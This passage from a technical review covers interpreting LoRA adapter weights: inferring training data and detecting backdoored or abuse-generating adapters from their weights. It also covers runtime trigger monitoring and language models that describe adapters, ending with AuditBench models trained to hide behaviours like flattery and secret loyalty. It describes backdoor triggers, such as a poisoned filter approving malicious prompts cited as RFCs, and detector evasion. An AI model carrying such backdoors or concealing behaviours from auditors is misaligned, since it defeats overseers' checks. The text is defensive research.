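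GL-net didn't learn this signal, although its input contains it. It fitted the counts for its training adapters almost perfectly but did poorly on new ones. A sketch of the update along a fixed set of directions cannot give the update's norm exactly, as explained earlier. Adding the singular values to the inputs of GL-net's output stage would keep the network invariant and might combine the two kinds of information.

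### Image classes and text sources

GL-net's 90.4% accuracy on Imagenette is good evidence that an adapter's weights can be used to identify the broad kinds of images it was trained on. All the runs used the same prompt, so a network could not succeed by detecting the name of a class. But that accuracy is per class, and if errors are independent, GL-net gets the complete list of classes right for only about 36% of adapters.

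Results for text are much weaker. The Qwen2 adapters from the last section were trained on school science questions in the ARC collection, which come from 20 sources, such as Ohio Achievement Tests and the Virginia Standards of Learning. Putterman and colleagues kept the largest source in every run and dropped a random selection of the other 19. They trained metanetworks to predict whether an adapter had been trained on each of those 19. The metanetwork given ΔW was correct 62.5% of the time, GL-net 60.5%, and the other designs between 51.6% and 55.1%.

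The number of dropped sources was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 19, so answering "absent" every time is right 52.6% of the time. Even the best network, at 62.5%, is only about 10 points better. Someone who knew only how many sources were dropped could be right 75% of the time by answering "absent" for all 19 when the number was ten or more, and "present" for all 19 otherwise. The best network falls well short of that, and part of its small advantage over guessing could come from a rough estimate of the amount of training data.

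There are several likely reasons why text sources are harder to identify:

- The ten image classes are very different from one another, while questions from two state exams may cover the same science in much the same words.
- Each image was a tenth or more of its training set, while the ARC source present in every run has many more questions than any other.
- The image adapters shared one training recipe, while learning rates for the language adapters varied by a factor of 100.
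- The image adapters have rank 32 and the language adapters have rank 4, with only the key and value matrices adapted.

Putterman and colleagues also cite work finding that it is hard to tell from a language model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that text leaves a weaker trace than images. An experiment on text with clearly different topics and a fixed training recipe would help. The one comparable test so far is the emotion-label test of Han and colleagues, where each adapter learned from a single short text and even W2T detected only a weak signal.

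### What linear methods find in large collections

The weights2weights collection, from *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, is a good place to look for simple structure. It contains roughly 65,000 rank-1 face adapters of 99,648 numbers each. Each adapter generates images of one synthetic person, labelled with 40 attributes. As the last section described, principal component analysis (PCA) of the flattened factors gives a space in which one can sample new faces and edit existing ones.

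Grävinghoff and colleagues tested how well a single direction captures each attribute. They fitted each direction to codes from their Transformer using ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients, and checked whether it ranked held-out adapters with the attribute above those without it. Sex and eyeglasses had the highest scores and gave the cleanest edits. Grey hair came close behind, while moving along the direction for an oval face made almost no visible difference. So a linear method finds features that are easy to see in a portrait, but has trouble with one that depends on the annotator's judgment.

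Many different directions fit the training labels equally well, because each code has 79,872 numbers and there were only about 5,700 training adapters. The evidence for the directions comes from the edited pictures and the held-out scores, though the scores are somewhat too high because of the overlap in people mentioned earlier.

Both studies use the factors without removing their ambiguity, which is small at rank 1. The weights2weights study flattens the factors as stored, and Grävinghoff and colleagues split them into tokens of 320 numbers.

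Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, cover a wider range of subjects. They trained 100,000 rank-1 adapters for Stable Diffusion on 264 classes of image, such as dog breeds, using 4 to 15 images per adapter. The classes fall into ten broad groups, such as dogs, cats and airplanes. Their experiments use at most 50,000 of the adapters and predict only the group, so they do not test whether the weights distinguish one breed from another.

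| Input to the classifier | 1,000 adapters | 10,000 adapters | 50,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened factors | 15.6% | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| Flattened factors after PCA | 42.2% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Summary statistics of each BA | 37.5% | 52.6% | 44.5% |

Guessing would give 10%. PCA kept 200 components in the two smaller collections and 1,000 in the largest. PCA helps when there are few adapters to learn from but discards useful detail when there are many.

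The statistics of BA are the only invariant input, and with 50,000 adapters they do far worse than the raw factors. This is not a fair test of invariance, because a few statistics per matrix, such as the mean and the largest entry, leave out the directions of the update, and because there is little ambiguity to remove at rank 1.

Another result is hard to believe. With 50,000 adapters, five statistics of the whole file, such as the mean and the maximum, scored 93.2%, almost exactly the same as all 99,648 numbers. The same statistics for each matrix separately scored only 63.7%, even though they determine four of the five whole-file statistics. In the two smaller collections, seven whole-file statistics also scored within about a point of the flattened factors. A mix-up in the inputs would explain this, and it would be wise to ignore the result until someone repeats it.

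### Images or prompts?

Duszenko and Bielak trained every adapter with a prompt that named its group, such as "a photo of sks dog". The classifier might therefore detect the effect of that word on the weights rather than the effect of the pictures.

One would expect to find traces of the word in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. The value matrix in these layers takes the prompt's word vectors as input. The gradient for A is built from these vectors, so training moves A in directions that depend on the words. The query matrix takes image features as input, but the model compares its output with keys computed from the prompt, so the words also influence the query matrix's gradient.

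Duszenko and Bielak's classifier identified the group with up to 97% accuracy from the adapter of a single cross-attention layer, even in the collection of 1,000 adapters. Most self-attention layers, which do not take the prompt as input, gave results close to chance.

*A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* found the opposite pattern in adapters that each imitate one of 140 artists. Each adapter had a random word as its identifier, and the automatic captions almost never named the artist, so the prompts rarely revealed who the artist was. Clustering the adapters by artist worked well on self-attention layers (94.8% on the adjusted Rand index, where 100% is perfect and random grouping gives about zero) and feedforward layers (96.5%), but much less well on cross-attention layers (67.3%). The two studies differ in rank, length of training and subject, so this is not a controlled comparison. But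 it fits the idea that the cross-attention result comes largely from the prompt.

Adapter weights encode what the training images show even when the captions don't name the category. In a smaller test, *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* trained 20 adapters on each of seven categories, including cars, trucks and penguins, and replaced the category's name in the captions with "object". The adapters still formed well-separated clusters, and in the first two principal components the closest pair was cars and trucks. The 93% and 97% figures are probably too high for adapters with uninformative prompts.

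Adapter weights can identify an artist more reliably than standard image features. On adapters that were not used to build the space, clustering by weights scored 96.5%, against 89.0% for the best image features, even though the image features came from the original training pictures. In a separate test, searching with one adapter still retrieved others trained on entirely different pictures by the same artist. One search distinguished the Japanese printmaker Utagawa Kuniyoshi from his apprentice Yoshitaki.

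These adapters have rank 16, so the ambiguity is much larger than at rank 1, yet the method simply flattens the factors and applies PCA. The paper describes its clusters as robust to changes of random seed, but the adapters probably all shared the same starting A. Independent starts would give the rank coordinates random signs, so the factors of adapters trained on the same pictures would average to zero, and artists could not form clusters around different centres.

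### What publishing an adapter discloses

Publishing an adapter can disclose something about its training data, even if the publisher never releases the data. How much this matters depends on what one could learn by running the model. An adapter made to imitate a painter will do so for anyone who loads it, so identifying the painter from its weights does not expose a secret. Using the weights does take less work, because it requires no prompts or generated pictures. For the collection of 140 artists, generating the pictures took about 210 GPU hours. An artist could also use the weights to search a hub for unauthorised imitations.

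Dataset size is a clearer example of a leak, because it is hard to infer from a model's output. It matters for two known privacy attacks. Membership inference tests whether a particular image was in the training set, and model inversion tries to reconstruct the training images. An attacker who doesn't know how many images there are cannot tell when the search is complete. Salama and colleagues also suggest that a stock photography company could charge customers by the number of its images they used to fine-tune a model.

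The attack needs few adapters if the attacker knows the base model and the training recipe. A predictor trained on a single subject, with one adapter for each of six dataset sizes, reached about 80% accuracy on sets of up to 50 images. Adding mirror images to the training set is a simple defence, and it lowered the full predictor's accuracy from 86.1% to 59.7%. That is still far above the 17% expected from guessing, so mirroring makes the estimate less reliable but does not hide the size.

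These experiments suggest that the weights of an image adapter with a known training recipe can be used to estimate how many pictures it was trained on and to identify their general subject or style. None of the experiments recovered a training picture from an adapter or established that a particular photograph was used. For language models, the evidence that adapter weights leak information about the training data is weak so far.

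The faces in the weights2weights collection are synthetic, but the method can turn a single photograph of a real person into a point in its space of adapters. Grävinghoff and colleagues warn that someone could use this to edit the person's apparent age or sex while keeping them recognisable. They argue that anyone who makes an adapter of a real person should get that person's consent first.

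## Can harmful or backdoored adapters be recognised from their weights?

If an adapter's weights can reveal whose style it imitates, they may also reveal something the uploader wants to hide. Researchers have used weights to search for adapters that make an image generator produce illegal material, and for adapters that contain a backdoor, meaning behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. Several detectors have perfect or nearly perfect scores on adapters that researchers trained for the purpose, but these scores are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on a public hub.

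### Why not just run the adapter?

The usual check is to run a model on test inputs, but a backdoored model passes unless an input contains the trigger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B as a filter to recognise prompts that try to hijack a chatbot. Adding 25 poisoned examples to the 546 clean ones made the filter approve every malicious test prompt that began with a citation of a particular internet standard (an "RFC"). The filter was still right about 96% of the time on ordinary inputs.

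Testers who don't know the trigger have to guess something close to it, and what counts as close varies between models. Lelle's Qwen filter, whose trigger cited an RFC, also reacted to citations of other RFCs, but much less to citations of other standards bodies. Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on the same data, reacted to almost anything that began with "per", the first word of the trigger, even a nonsense phrase starting with "perfunctory". With a different trigger, a bogus administrator's authorisation, the poisoned Qwen filters hardly reacted to test prompts unlike it.

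A detector that uses only the weights needs no guesses. It is also fast, and Lelle needed less than a second of CPU time per adapter. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* explains that generating a test image from an adapter suspected of producing child sexual abuse material may itself be illegal, so moderators cannot check such an adapter by looking at its output and must rely on the weights.

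### A classifier on the full update

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built the largest collection of adapters for training a backdoor detector. It has 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, covering seven base language models and several kinds of trigger. The backdoored adapters were trained on data in which 5% of the examples were poisoned.

For Llama 2 7B, their detector multiplies out the updates to the query and value matrices in all 32 layers and stacks them. This gives 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer shrinks this input, and an ordinary network then classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored. Because the input is ΔW, the detector is invariant under the general linear symmetry. But the network accepts only one input size, so a base model with different dimensions needs a new classifier.

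Sun and colleagues tested the detector on eleven combinations of dataset and attack, and its accuracy was between 98.3% and 100%. When trained on only 100 adapters, it reached 97% on one dataset. A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was at least 96% accurate at all the other ranks tested, from 8 to 2048. The best competing method, which requires running the model, scored 88% on a film-review classifier and 51% on instruction-following models, where guessing gives 50%.

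Performance was much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Sun and colleagues trained separate classifiers on four kinds of trigger in adapters that sort news stories: a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical style.

| Trained on | Tested on rare word | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
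| Fixed sentence | 54.3% | 98.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Sentence structure | 56.7% | 61.3% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Biblical style | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |

Only one of the twelve transfers worked. The classifiers had mostly learned what a particular attack does to the weights. Some of the signal still carried over, since the scores often ranked backdoored adapters above clean ones even when the cut-off was in the wrong place. The fixed-sentence classifier, for example, scored the backdoored adapter above the clean one in 96.5% of pairs on biblical-style adapters, although its accuracy there was 64.3%.

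Training on three kinds of trigger and averaging the weights of three such classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth kind to between 90% and 95%. But all four attacks make the model answer "World" whatever the story is about, so a classifier could recognise the fourth attack by this shared effect. A backdoor with both a new trigger and a new effect would be a harder test.

One result suggests that the classifier detects something other than the backdoor itself. Sun and colleagues applied a classifier trained on plain LoRA to AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Its AUROC was 0.000, where random guessing would give 0.5, so it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Unless someone swapped the labels, the classifier had found a property that separates the two groups perfectly, but the values that indicate a backdoor in plain LoRA indicate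 a clean adapter in AdaLoRA.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

A detector can also work from a short summary of the update. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, compute five statistics for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
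- the share of σ₁ in the sum of the singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of σₖ in the sum
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

In the running example, with singular values 3 and 2, the first four are 3, √13 ≈ 3.6, 0.6 and 0.67. All five are invariant, though the first four contain no information about the update's directions. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, combines the twenty numbers into one score.

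The statistics are based on the idea that a backdoor should concentrate the update in one direction, because it is a simple rule linking a trigger to a fixed response. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found some support for this in adapters trained to output a word from the "HACK" family. They translated the leading output direction of one matrix into the words it makes more likely. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a word from this family ranked about fifth on average. At 3% it ranked about tenth, and at 1% it was usually missing from the top twenty.

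For each of three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B), the detector's weights and threshold were set using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and it was tested on another 50 of each. It made no mistakes in testing on any of the three models. It needs separate calibration for each model because an adapter's statistics depend more on the base model than on whether the adapter is poisoned.

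An earlier version of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, presented at ICLR 2026, covered only Llama 3.2 3B. It used a collection of 500 adapters and reported 97% accuracy on the test set, correctly classifying 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones. The method added the four updates together before computing the statistics, which is odd because the four matrices have different roles, and in this model the key and value matrices have a different shape from the other two.

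The earlier version also gives inconsistent figures for one example of a poisoned adapter. Its σ₁ is 8.5 and makes up 92% of the sum of the singular values, so the sum is about 9.2. The Frobenius norm cannot exceed that sum, but it is listed as 12.3. The example may have been only an illustration, but the inconsistency is a reason to want the newer result independently reproduced.

### Norms across the whole model

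For each of the 196 adapted matrices in Qwen2.5 1.5B (seven in each of 28 layers), Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of BA by the square root of the number of entries in the matrix. The standard deviation of these values across the model perfectly separated the 4 clean adapters from the 30 poisoned ones. It was between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) for the clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 for the poisoned ones.

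The gap between the groups is only 1%, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. If poisoning had no effect, the 4 clean adapters would have the 4 lowest values about one time in 46,000. Lelle tried 19 statistics, which makes it more likely that one of them would separate the groups by chance, but this is still improbable.

The statistic worked less well on other base models. On Qwen2.5 7B, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, its AUROC fell to 0.645, and none of the other statistics exceeded 0.70. The random seed changed the norms more than poisoning did. On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.556, close to chance, while the average norm separated 3 clean from 3 poisoned adapters perfectly. With groups that small, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would have a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly in one direction or the other.

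The rank-16 threshold also failed at other ranks. It caught none of the 3 poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all 3 clean ones at rank 32. A user can look up the rank in the adapter's configuration file and calibrate the threshold for it, but calibration requires a set of clean adapters for each rank and base model.

One of Lelle's statistics, the log of the ratio of B's norm to A's, is not invariant, because rescaling the factors changes it. It could still reach an AUROC of 0.867 on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 1.000 on Llama because all the adapters came from one training program and nobody had rescaled them. On a public hub, the ratio would partly reflect who made the file and how they saved it.

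### Concentrated or merely larger?

Lelle disagrees with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues about what a backdoor does to an update. In their twenty-number detector, measures of concentration were the most useful and norms the least. Lelle found the reverse, with most measures of concentration performing close to chance, and rejects the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction.

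The training data may explain the difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' clean adapters come from eight datasets, including school mathematics, programming and reading comprehension, but they do not state what data the poisoned ones were trained on. If that data was less varied, the poisoned adapters' updates could be more concentrated for that reason alone. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters were trained on the same data except for the poisoned examples, so that comparison is fairer, although it includes few clean adapters.

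The detectors also cover different parts of the model. In Lelle's Qwen2.5 1.5B adapters, poisoning raised the norms in the feedforward blocks by 1.9 to 2.9% and those in the attention matrices by 0.4 to 1.4%. Lelle then replaced the outputs of selected matrices in a poisoned model with those from a clean model. Replacing the outputs of the last feedforward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing those of the value matrices never brought it below 47%. This is one pair of adapters, but it suggests that a detector restricted to attention matrices, as the other two are, can miss the matrices that contribute most to a backdoor.

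### Screening image adapters for abuse material

The UK AI Security Institute's study, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, trains its detector on adapters for harmless subjects related to the target, mainly the apparent age of the people in synthetic portraits. It uses no harmful adapters at any stage. The detector's input is u₁, the leading output direction of each adapted matrix, which is invariant once its sign is fixed.

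The study trained 300 Stable Diffusion adapters on faces of children, young people and adults. A simple classifier on u₁ distinguished the three groups with an average AUROC of 0.993. All the faces came from one dataset, so differences between photo collections cannot explain the score.

To guard against confounding by the training recipe, the study also varied the rank, learning rate and optimiser at random, then tried to predict each from u₁. The scores were 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43, all close to chance. This makes sense, since u₁ leaves out the strength of the update.

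A broader test with 957 adapters in seven categories, such as birds, textures and animal species, gave an AUROC of 0.976. Most categories had a dataset to themselves, so the classifier could have been recognising the dataset instead of the subject. To check, the study trained a bird detector on adapters from one source of bird photographs and tested it on adapters from another. Its AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, against 0.957 when it was trained on examples from both. Part of the signal therefore comes from the source of the photographs, but a good part comes from their subject.

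A useful screen must also avoid flagging unrelated adapters. When applied to 627 adapters trained on birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover, the age classifier never gave any age group a probability above 70%. Another test used 270 adapters trained on mixtures of adult and child portraits. The estimated probability of "child" rose steadily with the share of child portraits (rank correlation 0.94).

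The age classifier held up well when the study altered the weights:

| Change to the adapter | AUROC for age |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| Random noise as large as the weights | 0.985 |
| Random noise twice as large | 0.971 |
| Multiplying the update by 4 or by ¼ | 0.992 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.990 |

Rescaling cannot change u₁, so the fourth row confirms only that the software works. The other rows are more informative, but they test accidental damage better than deliberate evasion. The study mentions two further evasion methods that were moderately effective but withholds the details.

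Age was harder to detect when the adapter showed it only in response to a trigger word. In 60 such adapters, the average AUROC was 0.83, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for young people. The chance level for AUROC is 0.5, but the study compares 0.83 with 0.33, the chance level for accuracy with three classes, which overstates the margin.

The largest uncertainty is whether a method that works on the proxy would also work on the real target. Abuse material combines children with sexual content, and the age classifier has learned to recognise only the first. Many legitimate adapters depict children, for example in family portraits or book illustrations, and an age classifier would probably flag those too. The study proposes weight screening as one layer of moderation, alongside metadata checks and matching against known images. It did not test the method on harmful adapters or on adapters that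 change only the part of the generator that processes the prompt.

### What a perfect score leaves open

A detector can separate two groups of adapters by any difference between them, including a difference in training. In the clearest example, the classifier in the study of image adapters separated adapters that learned age behind a trigger from those that learned it openly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the first group had also trained on extra harmless pictures, to keep the model's behavior normal without the trigger. The classifier may have detected the effect of training on those pictures rather than the trigger, and many people use such pictures for ordinary personalisation.

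Using one recipe for both groups removes this problem but makes small differences easier to detect than they would be on a hub. Lelle kept everything fixed except the poisoned examples and the seed, and could therefore detect a 1% change in norms. On a hub, learning rates, ranks and datasets all vary, and the much larger differences they cause would hide that change. A good test would vary the recipe at random in both groups and include clean adapters that have learned some harmless exception from a handful of examples, since learning such an exception might enlarge the norms as much as a backdoor does.

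The number of test adapters matters as well. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction p of clean adapters, the chance that it makes no mistake on n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. A perfect score on n adapters therefore still allows an error rate of about 3/n. (For very small n, one has to solve the exact formula.)

The table shows the highest false-alarm rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, and how many false alarms that rate would produce on a hub with 99,900 clean adapters.

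| Test | Clean adapters | False alarms | Highest compatible rate | False alarms on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each base model | 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, earlier version | 50 | 1 | 9.1% | 9,100 |
| Lelle, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4 | 0 | 53% | 53,000 |
| *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, unrelated subjects | 627 | 0 | 0.48% | 480 |

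These are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. They also assume, optimistically, that the adapters on the hub resemble those in the test. Lelle's limit is also too favourable because the threshold was the highest value among the same 4 clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same recipe would have a one in five chance of exceeding it. Sun and colleagues seem to have used about 100 test adapters in a typical experiment, so if half were clean, their perfect scores have the same limit as the first row.

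Even a detector with a known and low error rate will raise mostly false alarms if bad adapters are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are bad, and a detector catches 99% of bad adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

```
bad adapters caught       0.99 × 100      =   99
clean adapters flagged    0.01 × 99,900   =  999
share of flags correct    99 / 1,098      =  9%
```

Ten out of eleven flagged adapters are clean. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the flags correct, but confirming a rate that low requires testing about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm.

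Nobody knows how many adapters on public hubs are harmful or backdoored. The UK study searched the training records of 13,224 image adapters for a related warning sign, a rare trigger word combined with extra harmless pictures. It found 22 adapters with this sign, or about one in 600, but most of them may be harmless because ordinary personalisation uses the same technique.

A list of flagged adapters can be useful even if only 9% of them are flagged correctly. It narrows 100,000 adapters to 1,098, which a hub could test by running them. Deleting all 1,098 would be unfair because most were flagged wrongly. False alarms are a more serious problem when the suspected output is abuse material, because moderators cannot settle doubtful cases by generating images.

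Attackers who know how a detector works can adapt their backdoors to evade it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not do this. Sun and colleagues found that random noise did not help attackers, but that those who could train their own copy of the detector could often evade it. Strong changes usually damaged the backdoor or the model's normal performance, while milder ones sometimes worked with little damage to either. A published detector is therefore likely to do worse against a determined attacker than against the adapters in its own test set.

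### Watching for the trigger while the model runs

Another use of the weights is to decide what to monitor in a running model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) computes the SVD of the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights (ΔW for a LoRA adapter). It does this for the last matrix in each layer's attention block and the last matrix in its feedforward block, and keeps up to 20 leading output directions from each matrix.

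During normal conversations, the monitor measures how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction and stores the highest and lowest values so far. It flags a conversation if the value for any direction falls outside that direction's range, then widens the range to include it. The method needs neither examples of backdoors nor a classifier. It relies on the trigger making the model use a direction that fine-tuning added and that ordinary conversations hardly use.

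The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more conversations. If all n conversations are of the same kind, the latest has a 1 in n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has up to 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations. The actual rate should be lower, because an unusual conversation often sets several records at once.

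Zhong and Raghunathan tested a monitor on five LoRA backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It flagged every triggered conversation for four of them and 67% for the fifth, with false alarms on 0.2 to 0.4% of normal conversations. On models with fully fine-tuned weights, it caught 56% to 99% of triggered conversations, depending on the trigger, with about 1% false alarms.

They attribute the weak LoRA result to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the normal conversations. Each appearance widens the range that counts as normal. The same kind of backdoor was much easier to detect with other trigger words.

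This approach does not depend on a collection of poisoned adapters that may all have been made the same way, and each alarm comes with the conversation that set it off, so a person can see what the trigger might have been. The monitor can also remove the flagged direction from the model's activity, which moves the response closer to what the original model would have given. But the method only works while the model is running and the trigger is present, so it cannot show that an adapter is safe before people download it. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that it is not robust against attackers who know about it. Rare triggers also cause the same base-rate problem here as on a hub. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a service with a million conversations a day would have 3,000 false alarms to review.

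## Can a language model read adapter weights and say in words what changed?

A classifier can detect only the properties its builders chose, and they need labelled examples of each one. Sun and colleagues' detectors, for instance, mostly failed on backdoors with an unfamiliar kind of trigger. Someone who downloads an unknown adapter may not know whether to look for a backdoor, a political slant or a habit of flattering the user, so they would rather ask what the fine-tuning changed and get an answer in words.

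*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) turns this question into a well-defined task. Given a base model, a fine-tuned version of it and a plain-language question about how the two differ, the task is to produce a plain-language answer. Test cases are easy to make, because one can write the answer first and then fine-tune a model to match it.

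One approach is to train a language model, called a LoRAcle, that reads the adapter's weights without running the fine-tuned model. Another is to run the fine-tuned model and train it to describe itself. In less closely related work, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (*Weight Oracles*, 2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of whole networks with about 2,000 parameters.

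### From documents to direction tokens

*LoRAcles*, a paper from a workshop at the ICML 2026 conference, describes a method with four steps:

1. Train many adapters, each on a small set of documents.
2. Split each update by SVD and keep the strongest directions as vectors, called direction tokens.
3. Add these vectors to the internal activations of the base model.
4. Train the base model to answer questions about the documents.

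The training documents supply the answers, so nobody has to label behaviour by hand. The public *LoRAcles* training data covers about 27,600 adapters, each trained on 1 to 22 web documents. The answer to a question can be the topic in a phrase, a summary, a list, a particular fact, or a yes or no. For example, one adapter was trained on a page of asthma advice, and its question is, briefly, what the model was trained to know or do. The correct answer is yes for all four yes-or-no questions in the sample rows published with the data. If the rest are similar, a LoRAcle could learn to agree with any suggestion, so open questions are probably safer than leading ones.

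The model card of a *LoRAcle* for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a language model for programming, describes the second step in full. A Transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. In Qwen3-Coder-30B the vector has 2,048 numbers. Five of the adapted matrices in each layer take their input from the residual stream (query, key, value and the first two feedforward matrices), and two add their output to it (the attention output matrix and the last feedforward matrix). The LoRAcle receives the input directions v of the first five and the output directions u of the other two. These directions are all vectors in the residual stream, where the base model already represents what a text is about.

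With 16 directions for each of 7 matrices in 48 layers, an adapter becomes 5,376 direction tokens. The input directions come from the matrix

ΔWᵀΔW = Aᵀ(BᵀB)A

whose eigenvectors are the v's and whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values. (The QR–SVD procedure of W2T would give the same directions more cheaply.) The matrix depends on the factors only through ΔW, so refactoring cannot change it. In the running example it is diagonal with entries 9 and 4, and the two tokens are (3, 0) and (0, 2).

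Qwen3-Coder-30B has 128 versions of each feedforward matrix, called experts, and uses eight of them at a time. The method adds up the 128 matrices ΔWᵀΔW, which is equivalent to stacking all the updates into one tall matrix and taking its SVD. Averaging the updates first would weaken the signal about a hundredfold, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

### What happens to the signs and strengths

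The code keeps whichever sign the numerical routine returns for each direction, without applying a sign rule like W2T's. Such a rule would not add much, because only the relative sign of u and v matters, and the LoRAcle receives just one of these two vectors from each singular component.

ΔW and −ΔW therefore have the same direction tokens, up to arbitrary signs. The tokens for a query matrix also omit what the update does with the inputs it responds to. So a LoRAcle gets good information about which features an adapter involves, but much less about whether the adapter strengthens or suppresses them. Training rarely produces the exact negative of another adapter, so the LoRAcle may still infer from the overall pattern whether ΔW or −ΔW is more likely.

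The strengths are lost in the third step. The prompt contains 5,376 question marks as placeholders, grouped by the rank of the singular piece. The method comes from *Activation Oracles*, which trains language models to answer questions about another model's activations. At the output of an early layer, the LoRAcle changes the activation h at each placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖·v̂

where v̂ is the direction token rescaled to length 1. Every direction enters with the same relative strength, and only the grouping shows which pieces were stronger. The size of the update, which was so useful for estimating the number of training images, is therefore missing.

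The last step trains only a rank-256 LoRA adapter on the frozen base model, so a LoRAcle is itself a base model with an adapter. It works only for adapters of that base model, because the same vector has a different meaning in another model's residual stream.

### Does the answer depend on the adapter?

A language model can learn to write plausible answers without using the direction tokens. Many web documents are about health, sport or celebrities, so a vague summary will often be partly right. One test is to give the LoRAcle another adapter's tokens and see whether its predictions get worse.

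The Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle was tested this way on 181 adapters from outside its training set. The measure is the average loss on the words of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives those words a higher probability.

| Direction tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| From the right adapter | 1.80 |
| Random vectors | 2.49 |
| From another adapter | 2.68 |

The loss is a logarithm, so a difference of 0.88 means that each token of the answer was about 2.4 times as probable with the right adapter as with the wrong one. It was about twice as probable with the right adapter as with random vectors. The comparison with random vectors better measures how much the LoRAcle learns from an adapter, because a wrong adapter gives it misleading information. Even this comparison may overstate how much it learns, since random vectors are unlike anything in its training.

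This test is needed even when the training loss falls. *LoL LoRAcle v1*, a model card by ceselder, the Hugging Face user who publishes the LoRAcles, reports that further training on adapters for about 1,170 language tasks lowered the loss on held-out tasks from 4.09 to 1.32. In *LoL LoRAcle v3 (2-Q + fineweb mix)*, ceselder describes a later version whose loss fell from 2.47 to 1.34. In a separate check, its loss was 1.24 with tokens from the right adapter and 1.67 with tokens from another adapter. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the right adapter and presumably came from learning what descriptions of such tasks look like.

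The test also showed that the LoRAcle failed completely on Olmo 3.1 32B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. With the injection formula above, the loss was the same whichever adapter's tokens the LoRAcle received. Most recent language models rescale the residual stream before each attention block. Olmo does not, and ceselder concludes in *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)* that the added directions were therefore too weak to have an effect.

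The remedy was to multiply the added vector by a gain:

h′ = h + gain·‖h‖·v̂

If v̂ is at right angles to h, it makes up 50% of the squared length of h′ at a gain of 1, 80% at 2 and 98% at 8. With a gain of 2, the loss on 150 held-out adapters was 1.926 with the right tokens and 2.470 with the wrong ones, a difference of 0.544. With a gain of 8, the difference was slightly smaller, at about 0.50. The repaired LoRAcle correctly identified the topic of an adapter trained on stone-crushing machinery and mentioned cone, jaw and impact crushers, but it sometimes got specific names wrong.

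The Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle has the same weakness. It reliably recovers the subject and style of the training documents but can attach a fact to the wrong person or place, so its answers are a poor source for particular details.

### Hidden behaviours, triggers and scale

LoRAcles learn mainly from documents, but auditors care more about behaviour. The standard test is Anthropic's AuditBench, which has 56 fine-tuned models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, two models were trained on transcripts of conversations that demonstrate it and two on synthetic documents that describe it. All 56 were then trained not to confess, by one of two methods. The original models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and there are Qwen3 versions too.

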